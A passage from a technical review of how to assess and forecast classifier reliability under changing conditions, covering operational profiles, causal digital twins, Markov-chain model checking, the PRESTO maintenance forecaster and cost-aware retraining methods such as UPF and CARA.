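Many classifiers face conditions that a single number can't describe, such as weather, lighting or the habits of their users. Software engineers describe such conditions with an operational profile, a probability distribution over the inputs a program will receive in use. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) stresses that the same software can be more reliable for one user than for another. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that scored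 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. If 80% of a user's questions resembled the first test and 20% resembled the second, the model would get 84% right. With those proportions reversed, it would get 62% right.

A profile can also show that a change of use is dangerous before anyone tries it. In *Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks* (2019), all of a robot's harmful failures during testing occurred when its goal was set at 38.47 inches or more. The model predicts no harmful failures if future goals are spread evenly between 0 and 30 inches, but if they are spread evenly between 30 and 50 inches, 58% of the goals fall in the dangerous range.

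In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) divide the space of possible inputs into cells so small that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct label. For each cell, they estimate the probability that the next input will fall in it, which requires no labels. They also generate random inputs inside the cell and measure the fraction that the classifier gets wrong. They then multiply the two numbers for each cell and add up the products to estimate the probability that the classifier will get the next input wrong.

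In one demonstration, Zhao and colleagues divided a square of possible inputs into 62,500 cells. The average error rate of the cells was 0.30%, but it rose to 0.49% when weighted by the operational profile, which describes how likely inputs are to fall in each cell during use. The classifier made most of its mistakes near the boundary between the classes, where inputs were also common.

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the method can't cover images directly. For pictures of handwritten digits, Zhao and colleagues compressed each image to eight numbers and evaluated only the 170,000 most common cells. If a cell contains no labelled example, their basic method treats the classifier's own majority answer as correct. Such a cell would look almost perfect even if the classifier were consistently wrong there. They acknowledge this problem and suggest paying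 people to label such cells. They also assume that the available data are a random sample of the inputs the classifier will receive, although developers often balance the classes on purpose.

### Named conditions

Most operators would settle for a short list of conditions they can name. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) combine weather and time of day into such a list. They tested a widely used type of object detector on photographs taken from cars. The table shows how many of the people in the photographs the detector found.

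| Conditions | People in the photographs | People found | Estimated sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 24,650 | 16,101 | 0.65 |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 0.65 |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 0.58 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 0.25 |

The overall figure barely reflects the poor result in fog because fog is rare in the data. The estimate for fog is slightly above 5 out of 22 because CUBICS starts from a neutral guess of 0.5 for every condition and adjusts it as evidence arrives. A pessimistic starting guess would give 0.22, and an optimistic one 0.28.

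Suppose the detector must find at least 60% of people. If its sensitivity is 0.25 in fog at dawn or dusk and 0.65 otherwise, it falls below this minimum once about 13% of people are in those conditions. But 5 detections in only 22 cases are compatible with any sensitivity between about 0.08 and 0.45, so that share could be anywhere from 9% to 26%.

Good results in one condition can't replace missing data from another. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested this with neural networks that detect cars in laser distance measurements (LiDAR). The system rejects any detection whose uncertainty is above a threshold, and only a limited share of the accepted detections may be wrong. Some thresholds met this limit for nearby cars but not for distant ones, and some met it in clear weather but not in rain. The AUC did not fall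 in rain, so an operator who watched only the AUC would have missed the problem in rain.

Those results treat every LiDAR frame as an independent case, but successive frames from one drive are very similar. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead, neither of their two public datasets had enough recordings to show that the system met any of the limits. Even if the system makes no mistakes, it takes 299 independent recordings of a condition to show with 95% confidence that the average share of wrong detections is below 1%.

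Simulation can cover conditions that nobody has recorded. Cañas and Kerekes (2026), in *Quantifying System-Level Performance Bottlenecks in Hyperspectral Target Detection*, used a physics-based model of an airborne camera that records many wavelengths and is used to find small targets. The model calculates how the ground, the air and the sensor change the signal, and then how well a detector would perform. They varied seven properties over 28,000 scenarios. Haze limited detection the most, and detection dropped sharply once visibility fell to somewhere between 2 and 6 km.

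To find where a drop starts, Cañas and Kerekes draw a straight line between the two ends of the performance curve and take the point on the curve farthest from the line, which they call a knee. A knee differs from a breaking point because it depends only on the shape of the curve, not on the performance required. A detector can violate a strict requirement before the knee or still meet a lax one well beyond it.

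The frequencies of the operating conditions are also uncertain. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) uses a method suited to short logs, which adds a few imaginary cases that could fall under any condition. If 5 of 50 logged cases were in fog and the user adds 2 imaginary ones, the share of fog is between 5/52 and 7/52, or 9.6% and 13.5%. With 500 of 5,000, the range almost disappears. This range covers only the user's ignorance before the log began and doesn't include chance variation in the log.

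Operators also have to record the operating conditions, which often aren't among a classifier's inputs. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025), in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, reviewed 94 studies of monitoring with such outside information. They report that engineers often set alert rules by personal judgement, such as alerting on a 10% change in the share of premium accounts, and leave the reasons in chat messages. Engineers could justify such a rule with an environment model that shows how much the classifier's performance changes with that share.

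### Estimating a detector's curves from one image

An operator can look up a classifier's performance under a given condition only if they know which condition applies. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (Becker, Weiss and Hübner, 2026) describes a method that doesn't require the operator to identify the condition during use. It estimates from a single unlabelled image how well a detector would perform on images of that kind at every possible threshold.

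They degraded labelled photographs of people in 17 ways, including blur, noise, fog and compression. They ran the same detector on every version and recorded how its sensitivity, precision and false positives changed with the threshold. They then trained a small second network to predict these curves from the values the detector computes internally for one image.

The predicted curves of precision against sensitivity were off by 0.054 on average, compared with 0.128 for a method that always predicts the average curve. Averaging the predictions from 32 images reduced the error to 0.044. More images from the same condition would hardly help, because the remaining error is systematic.

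Becker and colleagues also used the curves to choose a threshold for each image, aiming to maximise the F1 score, which rose from 0.641 to 0.660. The best fixed threshold for each condition would have given 0.662. However, F1 is the wrong target for an operator who must meet a minimum precision. The new thresholds were mostly lower, and overall sensitivity rose from 0.51 to 0.57 while precision fell from 0.89 to 0.80.

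The same curves can be used to limit false positives, but only after correction with labelled data. Becker and colleagues set a limit of 0.1 false positives per image. Thresholds based on the raw predictions exceeded this limit in about 10 of 18 conditions, while thresholds corrected with labelled validation images never did.

The method is least reliable in conditions unlike those in its training data. In one test on new combinations of two degradations, it made fewer large errors than a method that matched each image to stored conditions, but the other method was more accurate for 54% of the combinations. Fog was a problem even though the training data included it, and choosing a threshold for each foggy image gave slightly worse results than leaving the threshold unchanged.

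### A causal digital twin

The models so far assume that the classifier's performance under each condition stays the same. A concept shift breaks this assumption, because the correct labels change even if the inputs don't. Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay address this in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, the source of the earlier example in which precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. They build a "digital twin", a set of equations that generates artificial cases with correct labels. They then change one equation and see how the classifier performs.

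Their data come from a survey on mental health in technology workplaces by Open Sourcing Mental Illness (OSMI). The classifier uses a person's other answers to predict whether that person has sought treatment. The method has five steps:

1. Learn the graph. An algorithm tests which answers are still related when others are held fixed, and uses the results to draw arrows from causes to effects. The researchers can rule out absurd arrows in advance, such as one from a company's policies to a person's age.
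2. Fit the equations. Each variable gets an equation that calculates it from its direct causes and some random noise. Variables without causes, such as age, follow the distribution in the survey.
3. Validate the twin. The artificial data must reproduce the relations between variables and the distribution of each one, and the classifier must do about as well on them as on real data. Its precision was 0.796 on both.
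4. Weaken one mechanism. The researchers multiply a coefficient by 1 + δ, so a δ of −0.35 makes that cause 35% weaker. They generate new cases for a series of values of δ.
5. Read off the breaking point, which is the smallest weakening that brings the classifier's performance below its minimum.

Lafrance and colleagues also tried the method on LUCAS, an artificial dataset with a known graph, and the algorithm recovered the graph exactly.

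In the main experiment, they imagined that people whose mental health interferes with their work increasingly try to help themselves instead of seeking treatment. To simulate this, they weakened the link between interference and treatment in 20 steps, up to 50%. They set the minimum precision at 0.70 because that is 40% better than guessing. A moving average of precision fell below this minimum when the link was about 35% weaker.

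That figure is approximate. Each step in the detailed results used 500 artificial cases, so precision had a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Precision fell to 0.68 at a weakening of 15%, rose to 0.75 at the next step, and was 0.72 at 35%. If the breaking point is instead defined as the first of three successive steps below 0.70, it comes at about 28%. In 50 repetitions with that rule, the 95% range was 21% to 44%. Larger samples would narrow this range, and a twin can generate as many cases as needed. But the repetitions changed only the random draws, so the range doesn't include any error in the fitted equations.

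The choice of graph mattered less. Lafrance and colleagues built three other twins with different graphs, one of them deliberately implausible, and the breaking point stayed between 30% and 40%. They also weakened the mechanisms behind the other four of the classifier's five most influential inputs. None of these changes brought precision below 0.70, even when the mechanism was weakened by 50%, so an operator can concentrate on the one relationship that matters.

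The monitors that used no labels could not give a reliable signal in the main experiment, because the researchers changed only the equation that produces the correct label and left the input distribution unchanged.

The detector that used labels raised an alarm when precision fell more than 5 points below its starting value. It first raised one at 15% weakening when labels arrived immediately, and at 25% when they arrived a week late.

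The twin relies on five assumptions:

- The survey includes every common cause of the variables in it.
- Variables that look unrelated really are, and don't just have effects that cancel out.
- Once its direct causes are known, a variable depends on nothing else except its own effects.
- No variable causes itself through a loop.
- The equations are linear, or logistic for categories.

The first is hard to believe for mental health, where income or a recent bereavement could affect both work and treatment. The survey also questioned people only once, so the assumption that interference affects treatment, and not the reverse, depends on how the questions were worded.

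Validation can't show whether the altered twin is realistic, because it compares the twin with the world before the change. There is some reason to doubt that it is, because the share of people who seek treatment should fall if people are turning away from it, and in the simulation that share hardly fell, from about 53% to 50% according to the paper's performance figures. The experiment therefore shows what happens when interference becomes a poorer guide to who seeks treatment, but provides little evidence about a general fall in demand for it.

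### A breaking point has no date

In the label-delay test, the classifier reached its breaking point on about day 23. That date depends entirely on the assumption that 300 cases arrive each day, which makes each step last 1.7 days. If the link weakened by 2.5% every three months instead of every 1.7 days, the classifier would take three and a half years to reach the same point, and labels that arrived a month late would still be early enough.

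The clinic also can't tell from the 11.5% prevalence threshold alone when precision will fall to 0.70. If prevalence falls from 20% by half a point a month, precision will reach 0.70 after 17 months. If it falls by two points a month, that will take just over four months. If it varies between 14% and 26% with the seasons, precision may never fall that low. To forecast a date, the clinic also needs to model how prevalence changes over time, for example with a trend line or a Markov model, which gives the probability of each possible next state.

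Several conditions may also change together. If prevalence falls to 13%, the screening classifier's precision is 0.73. If specificity falls to 0.94 while prevalence stays at 20%, precision is 0.79. Neither change alone causes a violation, but together they reduce precision to 0.69. A clinic that checked only whether prevalence had fallen to 11.5% would miss this violation.

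## Predicting the time of a violation with Markov models

To predict when the breaking point will be reached, the clinic has to describe how prevalence changes from month to month. One simple way is to use a Markov chain, which consists of a set of states and the probability of moving from each state to each of the others in the next step. These probabilities depend only on the current state, not on earlier ones.

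Suppose the clinic sorts months into three levels of prevalence. The numbers in the last three columns are invented for illustration.

| This month's prevalence | Precision | Next month high | Next month medium | Next month low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (20%) | 0.82 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Medium (15%) | 0.76 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Low (10%) | 0.67 | – | – | – |

Low prevalence violates the minimum precision of 0.70, and the chain stops there because the clinic wants to know when the first violation will happen. If prevalence is high now, the chance that it is medium next month and low the month after is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. Adding up the probabilities of all possible routes to low prevalence gives a 10% chance of a violation within six months and a 27% chance within a year. The average time to the first violation is 30 months. The chain gives the clinic a probability for every date, rather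 than the single date a trend line would give.

These probabilities are hard to estimate from short records. If the two downward moves each had a probability of 0.05 instead of 0.1, the average wait would be 80 months. In 20 months of high prevalence, the clinic would expect one downward move at 0.05 and two at 0.1, so it could hardly distinguish the two probabilities from its records. The chain's forecast also depends only on the current month's prevalence. A month at 15% gives the same forecast whether prevalence has been falling for a year or has just risen, so the chain suits random fluctuations better than a steady decline.

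### Requirements that software can check

Calculating such probabilities by hand becomes impractical with more than a few states. Probabilistic model checkers are programs that calculate them from a model and a precisely written requirement. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) traces the field to the 1980s, when researchers wanted to prove that randomised algorithms worked. Engineers have since applied the method to airbags, pacemakers and satellites. Two of the main programs are PRISM and Storm.

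Users often write the requirement in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), a notation for statements about what will happen in a Markov chain and how likely it is. A few examples cover most of what a forecast needs:

- P≥0.8 [F success] requires the chain to reach the state "success" eventually with a probability of at least 0.8. F is short for "in the future".
- P≤0.25 [F≤12 low] requires the chance of low prevalence within 12 steps to be at most 25%. The clinic's chain fails this, because the chance is 27%.
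- P≥0.6 [¬correction U success] requires a probability of at least 0.6 that the chain reaches success without passing through "correction" first. The sign ¬ means "not", and U means "until".

The notation can also express a limit on an expected total, such as time or energy. The checker's answer is correct for the model it receives, but any error in the transition probabilities carries over into the answer.

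### A formula for a fruit-picking robot

*Predicting Nonfunctional Requirement Violations in Autonomous Systems* (Fang, Getir Yaman et al., 2024) uses model checking to forecast when a system will violate a requirement. Its method, PRESTO, is for robots and other autonomous systems that wear out gradually. Each state in the Markov chain is a step of a task, and the probability that the step succeeds reflects the environment. Some of these probabilities are left as variables because their values will change during operation.

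In one of their examples, a robot on a farm must pick a fruit successfully with a probability of at least 0.8:

1. The robot moves into position beside the fruit. This succeeds with probability 0.90*a*. If it fails, the robot gives up on that fruit.
2. The robot tries to pick the fruit, which succeeds with probability 0.95*b*.
3. If picking fails, the robot starts again from step 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise gives up.

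Both *a* and *b* are 1 when the robot works perfectly. Mud on the wheels might lower *a*, and poor light might lower *b*.

Call the overall probability of success *S*. The robot succeeds at the first attempt with probability 0.90*a* × 0.95*b*, or 0.855*ab*. It returns to the start with probability 0.90*a* × (1 − 0.95*b*) × 0.6, which is 0.54*a* − 0.513*ab*, and its chance of success from there is *S* again. Therefore

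*S* = 0.855*ab* + (0.54*a* − 0.513*ab*) × *S*,

and solving for *S* gives

*S* = 855*ab* / (513*ab* − 540*a* + 1000).

Storm produces this formula automatically, before the robot goes into service. Computing it can be slow for a large model, but afterwards the robot only has to insert new values of *a* and *b*.

When *a* and *b* are both 1, *S* is 0.879, above the minimum of 0.8. If only positioning gets worse, *S* becomes 855*a* / (1000 − 27*a*), which is below 0.8 when *a* is below about 0.913. Picking can deteriorate further, until *b* is about 0.828, because the robot can often retry a failed pick but never a failed approach. Positioning and picking therefore need different alarm levels.

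The formula gives the date of the violation once the operator knows how fast the values are changing. If *a* falls by 0.001 a day and *b* stays at 1, the robot will violate its requirement after 87 days. If both fall by 0.001 a day, it will do so after only 59 days, even though neither value will have fallen far enough to cause a violation on its own.

### Fitting the trends

PRESTO assumes that the robot can measure each of the changing values, or test itself to find them. It starts with a flat line at the value expected for a robot in good order. Each new measurement then sets off the following steps:

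1. Check whether the measurement is above or below the current line, ignoring differences smaller than a chosen tolerance.
2. If the last *N* measurements have all been on the same side, fit a new straight line to them. Otherwise keep the old line.
3. After a new fit, insert the lines for all the values into the formula and solve for the next time at which the result crosses the minimum.
4. If that time is less than a chosen warning window away, call for maintenance.

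A series of straight lines can follow a curve, and the rule in step 2 avoids constant refitting because random noise rarely puts hundreds of measurements in a row on the same side of the line. The main experiments used an *N* of 400. This is reasonable for a robot that takes a measurement every few minutes, but a clinic that estimates prevalence once a month would have to wait 33 years to refit the line.

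The clinic would need a much smaller *N*, which makes the slope uncertain. With 1,000 patients a month, a prevalence estimate based on the share of patients flagged has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. Suppose true prevalence is falling by half a point a month. A line through six monthly estimates has a slope with a standard error of about 0.37 points, so the fitted trend could range from a slight rise to a fall of 1.2 points a month. Twelve estimates narrow the range to a fall of between 0.25 and 0.75 points a month, but by then prevalence is down to 14%, and five of the 17 months before the violation remain.

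PRESTO returns a single date with no confidence interval. Fang and colleagues suggest that future versions could derive one from the scatter of the measurements around the fitted line. Their proof that the algorithm returns the correct date assumes that every value will stay on its fitted line.

If the decline speeds up, the predicted date will be too late. Suppose the robot's *a* falls along an exponential curve and reaches 0.913 on day 100, when it is falling 2.7 times as fast as at the start. Extending the slope on day 50 would give a predicted violation on day 115, and extending the slope on day 80 would give day 102. The error shrinks as the violation approaches, so the method may be accurate enough for a warning a few days ahead but not for a long-range forecast. In an early test of the method in *PRESTO* (2022), violations at 89 and 105 minutes were predicted for 97 and 115 minutes,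 which was 8 and 10 minutes too late.

Seasonal changes cause the opposite error. If the clinic's prevalence swings smoothly between 14% and 26% every year, it is falling by about three points a month when it passes 20% on the way down. A line fitted at that moment predicts a violation in less than three months, although prevalence will start rising again at 14%. The clinic would get the same false alarm every year. Fang and colleagues plan to add seasonal patterns, but they leave sudden changes to other methods. If a laboratory suddenly stops sending test results, for instance, there is no trend to fit.

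### What PRESTO achieved in simulation

Fang and colleagues tested the method by simulating six months of work by the fruit picker and a year of work by a robot that helps people with restricted mobility get dressed. The dressing robot needed a probability of at least 0.75 of succeeding and at least 0.6 of succeeding without a correction, and it had to finish in 38 seconds on average. After every service or repair, the simulated robot was as good as new and began to deteriorate again.

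They compared PRESTO with servicing at fixed intervals. The table shows the average number of violations without any fixed services, and how many fixed services it took to avoid violations altogether.

| | Fruit picker | Dressing robot |
|---|---|---|
| Violations, repairs only | 48 | 17 |
| Violations with PRESTO | 3 | 6 |
| Fixed services needed without PRESTO | over 100 | 40 |
| Fixed services needed with PRESTO | 50 | 35 |

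PRESTO prevented 94% of the fruit picker's violations and 65% of the dressing robot's. The last row excludes the extra services that PRESTO called for, so the total number of services was higher.

Whether those services save money depends on how much cheaper they are than repairs. Let a service cost *c*₀ and a repair after a violation cost *c*₁. Correct warnings (TP) and false ones (FP) each lead to a service, and each correct warning saves a repair. Compared with repairs alone, PRESTO therefore pays if (TP + FP) × *c*₀ is less than TP × *c*₁, which means

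*c*₁ / *c*₀ > 1 + FP / TP.

If a repair costs three times as much as a service, servicing after every warning saves the operator money as long as there are fewer than two false warnings for every correct one. The same rule would help the clinic decide whether to act on a forecast, provided that acting early prevents the violation.

Fang and colleagues report that when a repair costs two or three times as much as a service, relying on repairs alone costs at least twice as much as using PRESTO. Their average counts support this for the fruit picker at the higher price, but not for the dressing robot. At that price, the robot's 17 repairs without PRESTO would cost as much as 51 services. With PRESTO, its six repairs and at least 11 services would cost at least as much as 29 services, so repairs alone would be at most 1.8 times as expensive.

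The results depended heavily on the warning window. The researchers used 10 hours for the fruit picker and 40 for the dressing robot, and then tried other values. With a window of only five hours, the fruit picker had the most unpredicted violations. Longer windows prevented more violations until none were left, but they also meant servicing robots that could have worked for longer. The choice of *N* mattered less. On a laptop, solving the formula for a date took an average of 34 milliseconds for the fruit picker and 15 for the dressing robot, too little to cause a noticeable delay.

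Two features of the simulations made the task easier than it would be on a farm. Fang and colleagues scaled each simulated decline to end in a violation, so a "false" warning was one that came too early. They never tested how often PRESTO would warn about a robot that would stay above its minimum. They also found that doubling the noise made little difference, but according to their published procedure, they smoothed each series with a polynomial after adding the noise. PRESTO therefore received wavy trends instead of the scattered readings of a real sensor. They acknowledge that the method still needs testing on data from real systems, and neither robot's model included a classifier.

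### Putting a classifier into the chain

A Markov chain can represent a classifier as a step that is right or wrong with probabilities taken from its confusion matrix. In the clinic's chain, these probabilities are the sensitivity of 0.90 and the false positive rate of 0.05, and the prevalence is the probability that a patient has the condition. Precision is a ratio of polynomials in these three numbers. The fruit picker's formula is also a ratio of polynomials, so PRESTO's calculation works for precision too.

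This lets the clinic forecast the combined effect of several changes. Suppose prevalence falls by half a point a month, which by itself would cause a violation after 17 months, and the false positive rate rises by a tenth of a point a month. After *t* months,

- prevalence is 0.20 − 0.005*t*, and
- the false positive rate is 0.05 + 0.001*t*.

Inserting both into the precision formula and setting precision equal to 0.70 gives a quadratic equation whose solution is about 12 months. The slow rise in false positives would take nearly four years to cause a violation by itself, but here it brings the date forward by five months.

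The difficulty is measuring the two trends separately. The clinic can't do this from the share of patients flagged, so it needs results from follow-up examinations. If these take two months, its estimate of the trend in false positives is always two months out of date.

Calinescu, Imrie, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components*, also put a neural network's error rates into a Markov chain, but they use it to design the software that acts on the network's output. Their method, DeepDECS, runs automatic checks on the output and uses different error rates for outputs that pass and outputs that don't, so the software can respond more cautiously to the doubtful ones. They compare the checks to true-or-false questions a doctor asks about a diagnosis. The doctor knows from past cases how often the diagnosis is right for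 each combination of answers, and can decide when to trust it and when to ask a colleague or order a blood test.

The University of York describes one application in *Combined verification for the safety of autonomous driving*. A network uses biometric and vehicle data to predict how quickly a driver would respond if asked to take over. If the driver seems too distracted, the software gives a visible, audible or physical alert. DeepDECS designs this software in advance from measured error rates. It doesn't detect or forecast violations, and its guarantees no longer hold if those error rates change on the road.

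A Markov chain can also badly underestimate the chance that a classifier makes the same error repeatedly. Suppose a network recognises a distracted driver 90% of the time and checks three times. If the checks are independent, the chance of missing the driver every time is 0.1³, or 0.1%. If the driver's sunglasses caused the first error, they will probably cause the next two, and the chance could be close to 10%. The standard chain assumes the checks are independent unless its states record why the network failed.

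The fruit picker's formula makes the same assumption about retries. If the robot could never pick a fruit after failing once, only first attempts would count. Success would then be 0.855*ab*, and *a* could fall only to 0.936. At a loss of 0.001 a day, the violation would come after 64 days instead of 87. Data on first attempts can't reveal this error, so the operator has to record retries separately.

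### Deciding when retraining pays

After a violation is forecast, someone still has to decide what to do about it. Retraining costs money and takes time, and it may not help. *A Probabilistic Model Checking Approach to Self-adapting Machine Learning Systems* (Casimiro, Garlan and colleagues, 2021) uses the model checker PRISM to compare the options. It models the decision as a Markov decision process, a Markov chain in which someone chooses an action at certain points. The user assigns rewards and costs to outcomes, and PRISM finds the choices with the highest expected total, called the utility.

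Their example is a system that receives computing jobs and uses a classifier to send each one to the faster of two platforms. The model represents the classifier only by its confusion matrices, one for each type of job, and a count of new examples since the last training. Before each job, the system either retrains the classifier or does nothing. Retraining removes a fraction of the classifier's errors equal to 0.1 times the number of new examples, so six new examples raise an accuracy of 95% to 98%.

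The classifier correctly classified 95% of familiar jobs and 50% of unfamiliar ones. Retraining was always worthwhile when its cost was very low. At higher costs, it was worthwhile only if unfamiliar jobs were common, and the longer retraining took, the lower its cost had to be. It was rarely worthwhile if both platforms were usually equally fast, because choosing the wrong one did little harm. This result is useful to operators who see accuracy falling, since the drop may do too little harm to justify the cost of retraining.

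However, the assumed benefit of retraining is much too simple, because it implies that ten new examples would make any classifier perfect. Casimiro and colleagues recognise that the true relation between new examples and accuracy is probably not linear and that accuracy will eventually level off.

In *A Framework for Adapting Machine Learning Components*, Casimiro, Romano and colleagues (2022) replaced the rule with models trained on data about payment fraud detection. Using a public set of real transactions, they retrained a fraud classifier every 10 hours, 315 times over about 131 days. For each retraining, they recorded the classifier's performance before and after, along with measures such as how far the distribution of its fraud scores had shifted. They then trained separate models on these records to predict how much a future retraining would help.

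In the simulated operation, the system had to keep recall, the share of frauds it caught, above a minimum, and was penalized for violations. It also had a limit on false positives. At every interval, PRISM calculated the expected utility of retraining and of doing nothing, and the system took the better option. PRISM forecasts only a short period ahead, and it predicts performance under each option instead of the date of a violation.

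Suppose, for illustration, that retraining carries a penalty of 8 units and a violation carries a penalty of 10 units per interval. If retraining would lower the chance of a violation from 90% to 30%, it would reduce the expected penalty in the next interval by 6 units, which is not enough to justify it. If the improvement lasted for two intervals, the reduction would be 12 units and retraining would be worthwhile. The decision therefore depends on how long the improvement will last, which again depends on the environment.

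Casimiro and colleagues varied the settings one at a time:

| Setting | Value in the main comparison | Other values tested |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum recall | 70% | 50%, 60%, 80%, 90% |
| Cost of retraining, in units of utility | 8 | 0, 1, 5, 10, 15 |
| Time until the new classifier is ready | 0 hours | 1 and 5 hours |

The conference version, *Towards a Framework for Adapting Machine Learning Components* (2022), compared the method with periodic retraining, which follows a fixed timetable and wastes resources on updates that bring little benefit, and reactive retraining, which starts only after a drop in performance has already done harm. The model checker's choices came significantly closer to the best possible strategy than either.

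These experiments assumed that the system knew the classifier's current performance immediately. A bank may wait weeks to learn which payments were fraudulent, so it would have to choose between options using old figures. An extended version published in 2024 replaced the immediate figures with estimates of the classifier's performance. The system's choices again came significantly closer to the best strategy than periodic or reactive retraining did.

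The method also needs a long record of past retrainings. Producing 315 of them took about 12 hours on a 16-core machine, which is practical for a fraud classifier but would be infeasible for a very large model. A clinic that retrains once a year would never collect enough examples. For operators with little data, *When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) forecasts directly from past accuracy instead. If the environment changes in a new way, users of the Markov method must re-estimate both the transition probabilities and the predicted benefits of retraining.

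The clinic could still use the same kind of calculation for the simpler response of using the higher decision threshold, which has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97. At a prevalence of 10%, the results per 1,000 patients would be as follows.

| | Current threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| False positives | 45 | 27 |
| Missed cases | 10 | 20 |
| Precision | 0.67 | 0.75 |

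The higher threshold restores compliance, but if a missed case does five times as much harm as an unnecessary examination, it also raises total harm from 95 units to 127. The model checker would therefore recommend the change only if the penalty for a violation were more than 32 units per 1,000 patients. If a clinic set the penalty higher than that just to prevent violations, the software would miss ten more patients a month.

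## Forecasting accuracy from past performance and early signals

The clinic's 17-month forecast assumes that prevalence falls from 20% to the breaking point of 11.5% by exactly half a point a month. At 0.4 points a month, precision would drop to 0.70 after 21 months, and at 0.7 points a month, after 12. A year of monthly estimates can't rule out either rate, so the clinic should forecast a range of dates. The breaking point is also uncertain. If it could be anywhere between 8% and 14%, the range widens to between 9 and 30 months.

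The clinic could also skip the environment model and extrapolate from past precision, which falls from 0.82 to 0.77 in the first nine months. A straight line through the quarterly values reaches 0.70 after about 21 months. That is four months too late, because precision falls faster as prevalence declines, losing 1.5 points in the first quarter and 3 in the sixth. The environment model is more accurate in this example because it accounts for this acceleration, but many operators have only a record of their classifiers' past performance.

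### The Uncertainty-Performance Forecaster

The Uncertainty-Performance Forecaster (UPF), from Regol and colleagues, requires a record of this kind, with results from several versions of a classifier, each trained at a different time and tested on later data. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Classifier trained in | Error in period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 (forecast) |
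|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | 10% | 12% | 14% | 16% | 18% |
| Period 2 | – | 11% | 13% | 15% | 17% |
| Period 3 | – | – | 12% | 14% | 16% |
| Period 4 | – | – | – | 13% | 15% |
| Period 5 | – | – | – | – | 14% |

Holzinger and Colletti call a table like this a temporal drift matrix. Each row follows one classifier as it ages, and each column compares old and new classifiers on the same data. The columns matter because later data may be harder, as *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) points out. The oldest classifier's error rose by 6 points between periods 1 and 4, but a new classifier in period 4 still had an error of 13%, so retraining could have recovered only 3 of the 6 points. If the maximum allowed error were 12%, even constant retraining would not have met it in period 4.

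UPF fills in the last column and later ones as follows:

1. Fit a linear regression that predicts each known error rate from the training period, the test period, the gap between them and a measure of recent change in the inputs. This measure is the difference between the average inputs of the two latest periods.
2. Use the regression to predict the missing error rates, including those of classifiers that don't exist yet.
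3. Turn each prediction into a probability distribution.
4. Add up the predicted costs of errors and retraining over the remaining periods, once for retraining now and once for keeping the current classifier.
5. Choose the option whose total cost has the lower 95th percentile, which is the level that the cost has only a 5% chance of exceeding.
6. Add the new results when they arrive and fit the regression again.

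Step 3 uses the Beta distribution, which never goes below 0 or above 1 and so suits error rates. Its shape depends on two numbers, *a* and *b*. If the predicted error rate is μ and its standard deviation is σ, then

*k* = μ(1 − μ)/σ² − 1, *a* = μ*k*, *b* = (1 − μ)*k*.

For a prediction of 18% with a standard deviation of 3 points, *k* is 163, *a* is about 29 and *b* about 134. This distribution gives a 90% probability that the error rate is between 13% and 23%. Regol and colleagues use such distributions to decide when to retrain, but an operator could also use them to forecast a violation. If the maximum allowed error rate were 20%, the oldest classifier would have about a one in four chance of exceeding it in period 5 and about an even chance in period 6.

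To compare the two options, the operator has to state the cost ratio, which is the cost of retraining divided by the cost of getting every case in a period wrong. If retraining costs \$40,000, an error costs \$200 and the classifier handles 1,000 cases per period, the ratio is 0.2. Replacing the oldest classifier in period 5 would lower the error rate by 4 percentage points, so retraining would save money only if the improvement lasted more than five periods.

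Using the 95th percentile instead of the median makes only a small difference. The regression gives every prediction the same standard deviation, and both options add up the same number of predictions, so the two totals are about equally uncertain. Comparing their 95th percentiles is therefore almost the same as comparing their averages, apart from the slight skew of the Beta distributions. In a test on six datasets, using the 95th percentile lowered costs on five, by about 4% at most, and raised them slightly on the sixth.

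UPF treats the uncertainty in different periods as independent, which is a bigger problem for long forecasts. Under this assumption, if each period has a standard deviation of 3 points, the sum of eight error rates has a standard deviation of about 8.5 points. But if the slope is wrong, all eight predictions will be wrong in the same direction, and the standard deviation of the sum could be as high as 24 points. Label delay makes forecasting harder still because it removes the newest columns. In the example, a delay of two periods would leave only three of the ten known results, too few to fit the regression reliably.

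### CARA, the main rival

The Cost-Aware Retraining Algorithm (CARA) estimates a model's current performance rather than forecasting its future performance. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023), which introduces CARA, gives the example of a property firm whose customers ask only about mansions. If the price of studio flats changes, the firm's model makes more mistakes on new sales data, but retraining it would hardly help those customers.

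For each unlabelled case the classifier now has to handle, CARA therefore averages the classifier's mistakes on the latest labelled data, giving more weight to similar cases. It then does the same with labelled data from the time of training and subtracts the result. The difference, called the staleness cost, shows how much worse the classifier has become on these cases since training. The subtraction prevents pointless retraining when customers merely start asking about harder cases.

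CARA has three versions. The first retrains when the staleness cost passes a threshold, the second when the running total of that cost does, and the third at fixed intervals. CARA uses the threshold or interval that would have given the lowest total cost on past data.

Mahadevan and Mathioudakis compared CARA with the best retraining schedule that could have been chosen in hindsight. On electricity price data, the threshold version's cost was 8% above this ideal. The cost of never retraining was 17% above it, and the costs of two drift detectors that triggered retraining whenever they detected a change were 157% and 286% above it. On flight delay data, the threshold version's cost was 6% above the ideal, and the cost of never retraining was 141% above it. These costs are calculated with CARA's own estimate of staleness, so they don't fully test whether that estimate is correct. On the electricity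 data, the classifier was also more accurate with the two detectors (72% and 73%) than with the threshold version (68%), because the detectors triggered retraining much more often.

### How well UPF did

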